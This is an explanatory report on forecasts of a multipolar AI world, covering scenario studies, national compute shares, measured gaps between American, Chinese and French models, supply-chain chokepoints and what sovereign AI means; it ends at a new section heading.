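# AI development organised around several states, and technology firms tied to their governments

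## What the claim says and where it comes from

The United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and a small number of private companies build most of the best systems. Some foreign-policy analysts expect this to change, with several states becoming centres of AI development and leading firms becoming so close to their governments that they amount to national infrastructure. Governments would set AI rules with rival countries' actions in mind, and national security concerns would determine where money and components go. This is usually called a multipolar AI world, after the international relations term for an order with three or more great powers. If these analysts are right, a country's access to AI will depend on its alliances as well as its budget, and any agreement to limit dangerous systems will need more than two countries to sign it.

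### What an AI service is made of

Anyone who uses a chatbot relies on a chain of suppliers. Power stations supply electricity to data centres, which hold thousands of specialised chips. Cloud software divides the chips among customers, a model runs on them, and an application lets people use the model. These layers make up the AI stack, and a different company in a different country may own each one.

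The processing power that the chips supply is called compute. Developers need it to train a model and again every time somebody uses it. During training, computers process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A finished model is in effect a very large file of these numbers. This matters politically because a model, unlike a chip factory, can cross a border overnight if its owner publishes it or a thief copies it.

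An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a well-known one, R1, in January 2025. A government of modest means can run such a model on its own machines, and nobody abroad can switch it off. But the government still needs chips, and downloading a model does not give it the knowledge to build the next one. That is a serious handicap at the frontier, where models are general-purpose and at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level keeps rising, so a country that matches today's best model and then stops will soon be behind again.

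### Four claims in one

The forecast combines four distinct claims. One is that at least three states will be poles, each able to keep developing near-frontier AI if the others cut it off.

Another claim is that leading AI firms will enter lasting arrangements with their governments and supply services the state cannot easily do without. Governments have a reason to want this, since most AI funding is private. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

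One claim is that states will compete through regulation, tightening or loosening it to attract or protect industry. Another is that security officials will increasingly decide who may invest in an AI company and who may buy advanced chips.

The forecast's parts about companies, rules and supply could all come true with only the United States and China training frontier models. This would happen if both countries enlisted their leading AI companies for military work, each relaxed its safety rules for fear of the other, and each vetted chip sales and foreign investors on security grounds. Several states could also reach the frontier without close ties between companies and governments, for example if five countries each had a frontier company that sold to any customer and held no government contract. And a small state with no AI developer can loosen its rules to attract a foreign company's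 data centre. Evidence for one part of the forecast therefore does not support the rest. A defence ministry's contract with an AI company is good evidence of that company's ties to the state, but not of how many states can build frontier models.

### Hogarth's prediction

The British technology investor Ian Hogarth brought most of these ideas together in *AI Nationalism* (2018). Hogarth argued that progress in machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, would unsettle relations between states. It would create vast businesses, destroy millions of jobs and change warfare. Eventually it would also speed up science, which Hogarth thought might be the most destabilising effect of all. For example, a country with a lead in AI could use it to build the first viable fusion reactor. Hogarth expected that governments would have to get involved because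 so much was at stake, and that AI policy would become the most important thing they did.

Hogarth listed nine things a government can do about AI, roughly from most to least common over the previous decade. The first five were funding research, setting helpful standards, subsidising venture capital, investing directly in key companies and becoming their main customer. Next came blocking foreign takeovers, blocking foreign investment and blocking partnerships with foreign firms, followed by nationalisation. Hogarth predicted that governments would use the measures at the bottom of the list much more.

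Governments had begun to intervene in takeovers. In January 2018 France announced that foreign purchases of AI companies would need government approval, and in March Donald Trump blocked a $117 billion bid for the American chip company Qualcomm. Hogarth was most concerned about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. He doubted that the sale had left Britain better off, and asked whether the government should have stopped it or might still reverse it.

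Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to leading-edge AI research, so a country that attracted or kept a few dozen of them would gain a great deal. Britain and Canada already did far better at this than their size would suggest. Hogarth also expected economies to become more closed. Protectionism had made China the only country besides the United States with first-rank AI companies, and other governments would protect their own leading companies in turn. Laboratories might stop publishing some of their research to keep it from malicious users, and a Cold War dynamic could follow, favouring whoever was already largest.

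Some of the reasoning is out of date. When Hogarth wrote, the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, and he thought Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory match that from public funds. American private investment in AI is now above $109 billion a year, so competing would cost far more. Hogarth also predicted that the US government would bring no antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because it would want strong companies to compete with China's. It sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

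Hogarth did not welcome the future the essay described, warning that an arms race would speed up AI development and calling nationalism "a dangerous path". The best long-term arrangement, in Hogarth's view, would be a non-profit global body running AI as a public good, something between Wikipedia and the United Nations. But Hogarth wanted Britain to protect its AI companies in the meantime, because smaller countries with real AI industries would have the standing to push for a global arrangement later. The essay is therefore an early argument for wanting several centres of AI development, as well as for expecting them.

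Susan Aaronson's *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) distinguishes policies that advance a country's own AI from those that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI. It uses "AI nationalism" only for the second kind, whether or not the harm is intentional. The term therefore covers a rule that keeps data or chips from foreign developers, but not a research grant to a local university. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays, found that national industrial policies had largely reinforced the idea that AI deserves government strategies and money, and urged readers to scrutinise the public benefits claimed for those policies.

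### From prediction to scenarios

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), from the American research organisation RAND, sketches four near-term futures that differ in who controls AI. RAND put these scenarios to technologists, policymakers and scholars for criticism. In one, American companies stay in charge and the US government hopes to buy what they invent. In another, fear of catastrophe leads the US government to seize control of AI development, perhaps with allies such as Britain, much as it ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. In a third, a Chinese breakthrough takes everyone by surprise. In the fourth, governments, companies and universities around the world pool their funds and computing in a consortium.

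Several rival national programmes appear only as a side effect of the American takeover, when other governments start their own for fear of falling behind. The experts Pavel and colleagues consulted thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, but that it might do better than the United States at applying existing technology.

RAND's follow-up concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AGI is possible and would be transformative. Its eight scenarios combine two kinds of development (by one actor or by many) with four outcomes: the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose power, or development halts. Pavel, Ke and colleagues tested the scenarios in 26 interviews. They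 chose them for the size of their consequences, not their likelihood, and assigned no probabilities. Where the United States gains, a coalition of democracies leads if many actors develop AGI, and America is well ahead of everyone else if only one does ("The New '90s"). In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction prompts the world to stop development, according to RAND's newsletter summary, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025).

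In this scheme, decentralised development is different from a multipolar world. The many actors may include non-state ones, and in the "Cold War 2" scenario decentralisation mainly benefits America's rivals, especially China.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, describes another set of eight futures. It is by Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems in the US government. They argue that every confident AI policy rests on hidden assumptions, which they reduce to three questions. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, which far outpaces humans and improves itself, or will it level off for a time, strong in some areas and weak in others? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating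 on putting AI to use? Each question has two possible answers, which combine to give the eight futures.

| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | An arms race, perhaps with a second Manhattan Project | The United States alone at the top |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | All-out proliferation, with resilience the main task | A fleeting American lead |
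| Limited AI, hard to copy | A grinding innovation race | A comfortable American lead |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | A race to spread products abroad | A contest over deployment, as with 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman offer the table as a way to test policies, not as a forecast. They want officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would fail in the others. China is the only rival in the model because no other country now competes with the United States at the frontier, and they accept that the model would have to change if others emerged.

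How many states can stay close to the frontier of AI depends partly on how easily followers can copy the leader. A follower can steal a model's weights, find ways to train on older chips, or use distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. If such methods work well, many states can keep up at modest cost. But a state that keeps up only by copying would not be a separate pole of AI development, because it will stall once the leader finds a way to stop the copying.

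### Bego's argument

The fullest recent case for a multipolar outcome comes from Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs. Katja Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, accepts that the United States and China remain firmly ahead, and argues that trends visible in 2025 and early 2026 could loosen their hold. ("Dual-use" technology has both civilian and military applications.) The argument has four premises:

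1. Defence spending gives smaller AI industries customers and capital, and helps them mature.
2. AI companies are binding themselves to their governments, a trend Bego calls "patriotic tech".
3. States are seeking sovereignty over the AI they rely on, and will accept dearer or less advanced products to get it.
4. A fall in the valuations of AI companies would move demand towards cheaper models, which more countries can build or adapt.

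The premises about companies and sovereignty reinforce each other. When a government and its AI firms work closely together, a small country can direct scarce money and talent towards shared aims. But foreign customers start to wonder whether the product they bought will keep working if their government falls out with the supplier's. Bego notes that Washington already views Chinese technology this way, because Beijing expects private companies to contribute to military modernisation under its doctrine of "civil–military fusion". As more governments cultivate national champions, other countries' firms may come under the same suspicion. Buyers then turn to domestic or allied suppliers and pay what Bego calls a "sovereignty premium". If the dominant powers respond with threats, they give other countries another reason to stop relying on them.

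The premise about valuations depends on a distinction between three parallel races, which are to develop the most advanced AI, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. American spending is heaviest on the first. If investors decide that this spending will not pay off, attention would shift to the other two, where Bego thinks China and smaller countries are better placed. Bego accepts that governments might keep the spending going, or that the surviving giants might come out stronger.

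Bego concludes from this that the AI industry may become more securitised, multipolar and probably fragmented. Securitised means that governments treat the industry as a matter of national security that justifies exceptional measures. One or two actors would then find it harder to dominate either the supply chain or the technology's spread. This is mainly a conclusion about markets. It could prove true, with Indian, French and Korean firms all taking business from American ones, even if only two states could still build frontier models unaided.

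It is also a conclusion about the near future. Bego adopts a short time horizon, noting that a lot can change in twelve months, and assumes fairly steady technical progress. The paper excludes AGI, partly because experts disagree about what it would involve and partly because Bego thought it was at least several years away. Bego calls the paper's trajectories "inevitably speculative". RAND's 2025 scenarios begin with the development of AGI, so the two works can describe different worlds without contradicting each other.

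In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tom Tugendhat of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, looks at the same period and instead sees power concentrating in the United States and China. He defines sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced foundational systems, which excludes building applications on someone else's. Bego expects applications to be one of the areas where smaller countries gain, so a good part of their disagreement is about what to measure.

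Specialists are split as well. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), report a Council on Foreign Relations survey that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents rated how widely the ability to build frontier AI would be spread by 2035, on a scale from two or three actors to dozens. Continued concentration was expected by 46 per cent and diffusion by 54 per cent, and only a tenth placed themselves near the middle. The respondents came from the Council's own membership and a network of partner institutes, and 84 per cent of those who gave a location were in North America, so the figures do not represent world opinion. They also do not show how many people expect a third pole, because "actors" could be companies, and three laboratories in California would count as three actors. Expectations differed surprisingly by age,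 with 61 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, against 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

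## What makes a state a centre of AI development

Whether AI development is becoming multipolar depends on what counts as a pole. Writers use the word in three senses, and AI development can be multipolar in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of "multipolar"

In international relations, the poles are states. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the shape of world politics depends on the number of great powers. He ranked states by population and territory, resources, economic and military strength, and political stability and competence. A great power had to do well on all of these, because a state that can rely on nobody else needs them all to protect itself. An oil exporter with a small army would not qualify, even if other countries badly wanted its oil.

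In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether anyone will be in overall charge once machines outthink people. He uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single top decision-maker, which could be a world government, a dictator or an AI system. In a multipolar outcome, two or more powerful agents, some of them perhaps AI systems, compete with no such decision-maker above them. A hundred states with excellent AI would still form a singleton if one authority could overrule them all.

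Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in "The Technopolar Moment" (2021) that the largest technology companies are themselves geopolitical powers, and that they write the rules of a digital world that governments only partly control. Ownership of compute gives this argument some support. The American research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

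But all five companies are American, and the US government can give them orders. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy BCG, describes a case from June 2026. Days after the American company Anthropic released a version of its Mythos model to the public, the government directed it to cut off every foreign national, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for all customers. A company can have great influence over daily life and still be unable to refuse its government. *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), from Bremmer's own GZERO Media, looks at infrastructure by country. It reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the hardware behind it.

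If the United States and China each had three frontier AI companies, with no authority above the two governments, Waltz would call the arrangement bipolar and Bostrom would call it multipolar, while a follower of Bremmer might count six poles. The forecast of a multipolar AI world is mainly about states, so Waltz's sense of the term is the one that fits.

### What a state could build on its own

A pole must be able to stay near the frontier after other states cut it off. Like Waltz's ranking, this definition concerns what a state can do on its own. Many countries have good AI today because American companies sell it to them or Chinese companies publish it, and the June directive showed how quickly American sales can stop.

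Taken literally, the definition may mean that no state qualifies as a pole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the United States would therefore be in serious trouble without Taiwan. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), American chipmakers also get more than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials from China, which has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

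China's position is weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as its American rival Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in roughly a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on an Nvidia chip).

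A more useful version of the test is how long a state could keep up if its rivals cut it off but its friends went on trading with it. The chips it had already bought would not keep it near the frontier for long. Stanford HAI found that global AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a country with a tenth of the world's compute and no new supply would have 3 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after two.

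The United States passes this version of the test fairly comfortably as long as it keeps its allies. China would have its own engineers, power stations and chip factories, and could probably stay near the frontier for a year or two. Whether it could stay there longer would depend on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply.

National totals can make a country with less compute look worse placed than it is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment: a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but will struggle to make it cheaply or in quantity. The forecasting group AI Futures Project argues in *Why America Wins* that what counts is the compute in a single project, and that America's compute is spread over many companies. The group estimates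 that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If the Chinese government pooled Chinese companies' chips, it could therefore support a much larger project than DeepSeek's.

### Turning shares into a number of poles

Political scientists have a standard formula for counting the parties in a parliament while taking their sizes into account, and it works for states too. It divides one by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the total (1/Σs², where s is a state's share). Four states with equal shares give a result of 4. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so adding many small states hardly changes the result.

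MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, gives the United States an estimated 75 per cent of AI compute, China 15, the European Union under 5 and everyone else 5. With the European Union's share rounded to 5 per cent, the squares of the four shares are 0.5625, 0.0225, 0.0025 and 0.0025. They add up to 0.59, and 1/0.59 is about 1.7. Two states with 71 and 29 per cent would give the same result.

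Epoch has since produced a better estimate from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging (assembly into the finished component), so Taiwan's exports show where the chips end up. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made for itself. The effective number is 1.8 if one country holds all the rest, and 1.9 if many countries hold a little each. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. If China's share was still about 10 per cent, the effective number for that half-year was 1.6.

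The drop in China's share from 15 to 10 per cent does not mean that it lost a third of its position. An Epoch AI count of large chip clusters in May 2025 also put China at 15 per cent, but it covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that Epoch's cluster data give a lower bound for China. If China had twice the compute that the customs method estimates, the effective number would be between 2.0 and 2.2.

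The results differ on other measures. According to Lang and colleagues, data centres in the United States had a capacity of more than 50 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 31 in China and 12 in the EU. These figures include data centres that do no AI work. Stanford's 2025 AI Index credited American institutions with 40 notable models released in 2024, Chinese institutions with 15 and European institutions with 3.

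| Measure | Shares (per cent) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, early 2026 estimate (MUFG) | US 75, China 15, EU 5, others 5 | 1.7 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | US 72, China 10, others 18 | 1.8–1.9 |
| AI compute acquired in the first half of 2026 (Epoch AI) | US 78, China about 10, others 12 | 1.6 |
| All data-centre capacity, three largest holders only (BCG) | US 54, China 33, EU 13 | 2.4 |
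| Notable models released in 2024 (Stanford) | US 69, China 26, Europe 5 | 1.8 |

China's share of models is more than double its share of compute. One reason is that companies use most of their chips to serve customers, so America's huge stock of compute partly reflects its huge number of users. Another is that a count gives every model equal weight. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes any model whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A lower threshold makes more countries appear to be developing large-scale AI, and training at this one can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, so a modest university model counts as much as a flagship that cost a thousand times more.

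The formula also has a flaw that no choice of data can fix. The effective number is a fair summary of how concentrated AI resources are, but it cannot show which states could keep developing AI if foreign suppliers cut them off. A data centre in Abu Dhabi full of American chips adds as much to the Emirati share as one full of domestic chips would. Between the first and second rows of the table, China's share falls and the effective number rises because the "others" have grown, but that growth does not suggest a new pole.

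Counts of talent or users also don't show whether a state controls the technology. Britain ranks third for notable machine-learning models since the 1950s, according to BCG, but its most famous laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google. India has more than 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT, which is run by OpenAI, a company in San Francisco.

BCG's ranking combines 19 indicators under six headings: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. On most indicators the leading country scores 1 and the others score in proportion, and Lang and colleagues average the scores under each heading. They find the United States ahead, China closing the gap in compute, and the EU strongest among the middle powers. The ranking is a reasonable guide to overall strength but a misleading test of independence, since a high average can hide one fatal gap. Any country that faces no formal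 barrier to buying advanced chips also gets full marks for access to them. A country that imports every chip from American companies can therefore score higher than one that is under export controls and has learned to make its own.

### How far China and Europe are behind

The size of China's gap depends heavily on the test. The smallest figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one there by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, according to Stanford AI Index figures on the website *US vs China*. Arena's ratings work like those in chess. On ratings of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model roughly 56 times in 100. Voters mostly ask everyday questions that both models can answer well, so Arena is a poor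 guide to the hardest work.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

In July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at designing web pages in Arena's tests. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up at the frontier.

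Moonshot's own results were more mixed. The blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat the newer Fable 5 on only 12.

The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3's hacking skills within days of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. On a separate test of 41 real flaws in browser software, K3 never took full control of the target, which the best models did 20 times on average. The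 institutes called these tests preliminary, and they cover only one field. But they require long chains of correct steps, where small weaknesses add up, so they probably measure the frontier better than a popularity vote does. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated the overall gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and added that more progress now happens in a month than it used to.

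Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. It scored 55 on an index that combines ten evaluations and ranked fourth in the world, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that this would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. But by 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, though changes to the index may account for some of the difference.

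Measuring the gap in months gives a steadier figure. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new hacking exercises. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the institute's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held. The estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones, but because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, it is also a rough measure of how far China is behind the United States.

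Gaps like this measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's is now. They do not predict how long the follower will need to match the leader's current best, which could be much longer if chips run short. They also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but released no public version until June, so dating it by its release shortens the measured American lead by about two months.

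Whether China could stay this close on its own is harder to judge, because Chinese developers may be learning from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own advances in model design. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro good evidence for the company, since it arrived after American laboratories had strengthened their defences against distillation. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, so it shows only that Moonshot can improve an existing model under the tighter defences. The next model that the company trains from scratch will be a better test.

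Europe's best hope is the French company Mistral. BCG put its models 3 to 10 months behind the frontier, on an index that did not yet include Mistral Large 3, and noted that the company ranked 16th among AI laboratories on Arena. The Next Web reported that in late October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, according to its model card, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, although size is only a loose guide to ability.

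If a state needed only a developer within ten months of the frontier to count as a centre of AI development, France would qualify and there would already be three centres, but with a three-month limit even China might not qualify.

### Five hard cases

France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands all have something that AI developers badly want. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. For each element, they record whether a company headquartered in a given country does the work and whether the work takes place there. The answers can differ widely. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities but has a company in only one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to show government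 control.

France comes closest to being a third pole, because Mistral, a French company, can build near-frontier models. But Mistral's revenue, valuation and total funding are each only about 2 per cent of OpenAI's, by BCG's figures, and it depends on advanced chips from abroad. The whole EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. If France lost access to new chips, its share would shrink to almost nothing within two years if global compute kept growing at recent rates. The EU as a bloc would have a better chance because it has more money and a bigger market, but it would still have to make the chips.

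The UAE has energy and capital, and is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, equal to over 40 per cent of the EU's total data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, and if so, a country that hosts this much of it will matter. A host can threaten to seize the buildings or turn off the electricity, but it cannot make the next generation of chips and would struggle to replace the foreign companies that run the site. The UAE also develops its own models, but on imported hardware, so it too fails the test.

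South Korea supplies about 80 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which goes into nearly every AI chip. It also has Samsung, one of the very few companies that can manufacture advanced processors. South Korea is therefore second only to Taiwan among the five in hardware, and unlike Taiwan it makes both the processors and the memory. However, it has no frontier AI developer, and its factories depend on foreign machines.

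Taiwan makes the chips that nearly all frontier models run on, but mostly to foreign designs, and no Taiwanese company trains models that compete with the leading ones. The Netherlands is an even more extreme case. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the country has neither a frontier model nor a factory that makes leading AI chips.

None of these five is a pole, though three of them control chokepoints. A chokepoint can make a state less likely to be cut off, but whether the state is a pole depends on what it could do if it were cut off. Nobody is likely to cut off Taiwan's access to AI while TSMC can stop shipping chips, so Taiwan may be safer in practice than France. That is a good reason to take chokepoints seriously in diplomacy. But Taiwan resembles the oil exporter that Waltz left off his list, because it can do great harm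 to other countries' AI programmes without being able to run a leading one itself.

### Using AI is a different contest from inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which take decades to spread and eventually change most industries. Ding argues that the countries that gained most from them were those that spread them widely, which they did because they had a large supply of ordinary engineers.

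In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it was better at spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. A century later Japan dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States stayed ahead by using computers across its economy.

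If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead at the frontier may not matter much, and a country could become a leading AI power without being a pole. China's government seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). The official "AI+" plan calls for more than 70 per cent penetration of AI-enabled devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Lang and colleagues add that China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. They also projected that it would process over half of the world's tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in the second quarter of 2026.

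In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding found that the country did much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The newer figures do not settle whether this has changed, because some are targets rather than results, and token counts do not distinguish tokens used for a video game from those used to redesign a factory. China also still has about half as many robots per worker as the United States, according to Lang and colleagues. The best evidence of wider adoption would be faster productivity growth across many Chinese industries, which may take years to appear.

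Countries rank very differently by AI use than by compute. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the UAE and 61 per cent in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of that year. The United States came 24th, with 28 per cent. These figures show only that people have tried the tools, not that industry has changed as deeply as Ding describes. Even so, many more countries can lead in use than at the frontier, because leading in use takes skilled workers and willing companies, and those companies can rent or download the model.

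One country's hardware can help spread another country's models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the American data centres and cloud services that secure the US lead in infrastructure also give Chinese models a way to reach customers. A business that runs the Chinese model Kimi on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud adds to China's influence as a supplier of models and to America's as a supplier of compute. If the US government ordered cloud companies to stop hosting Chinese models, many of those customers would have to find another host or another model.

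## What sovereign AI means and how much of it states can have

Very few states could become poles of AI development, but dozens of governments want more control over the AI that their ministries, hospitals and armies use. They call this sovereign AI. The term means a state's ability to decide how to build, run and govern the AI it relies on, and a state can have a little of it or a lot.

Definitions of sovereign AI vary, partly because some of the people defining the term have something to sell. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) identifies the chip company Nvidia as one of the term's main promoters. Nvidia uses it to mean a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, which requires a lot of equipment of the kind Nvidia makes. A Stanford HAI research brief, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty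 Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), defines AI sovereignty more loosely, as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make independent decisions about AI. By that definition, a government that rents all its AI could still be fairly sovereign if it could change supplier quickly.

### Control, location and ownership

A state can have sovereign AI without making every layer of the AI stack at home. No country is that self-sufficient, and even the United States gets its best chips from Taiwan.

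Data residency, or keeping data on machines inside the country, also differs from sovereignty. It protects less than it seems to, because a foreign company may run the machines. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) contrasts local storage with data sovereignty, which requires legal and technical control over the systems that store and process the data.

Ownership does not guarantee control. A government may own a data centre whose software only an American company can update. Another may own none of the infrastructure but have some control through a contract that lets it inspect the system, approve changes and take its data elsewhere.

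How much control a government needs depends on what worries it. Chatham House reviewed the strategies of the EU and 16 middle powers (states other than the United States and China that have real AI resources). Their motives included security, growth, better public services, diplomatic leverage and national values. In South Korea, interest in home-grown models grew after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. A Korean model can give the Korean view even if it runs on American chips, but it will do little for a government whose main fear is that Washington will cut off the supply of those chips.

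### What control of each layer gives

Most governments already control the energy layer of AI. That control gives a state some bargaining power over foreign companies, as the UAE's example shows, but it doesn't enable the state to make chips.

A country needs control over its chip supply to add computing power without another government's permission. Chips already installed keep working if the supplier stops selling, so the harm from a cut-off builds up slowly. A country that has no chips yet is worse off. US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Japan trained a national model, Fugaku-LLM, on Fujitsu processors instead of Nvidia chips, according to a survey in Lawfare, though the Fujitsu processors rely on an architecture from the British company Arm.

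Putting a data centre in a country brings the machines under that country's law and lets its government decide who uses them first. Meinhardt and colleagues credit some of these projects with giving local developers their first access to AI chips. But whoever administers the cloud software decides day to day who can log in, which updates to install and whether the service runs.

A government that holds a model's weights can adapt the model as well as run it. If it trains the model from scratch, it also controls the training data. Switzerland trained Apertus this way, and the model is well below the frontier but good enough for some work. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, which it now does better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. This example comes from *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published by the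 Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, user feedback and links to outside services can bring back foreign dependence after launch, unless the state employs people who can check and retrain the model.

At the top of the AI stack, a government can decide how its schools and tax offices use AI without controlling any of the layers below. OpenAI for Countries, which had 18 initiatives by June 2026, works roughly this way. Governments adapt OpenAI's products to local languages and services but cannot inspect or modify the underlying model.

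### The CLOUD Act and sovereign clouds

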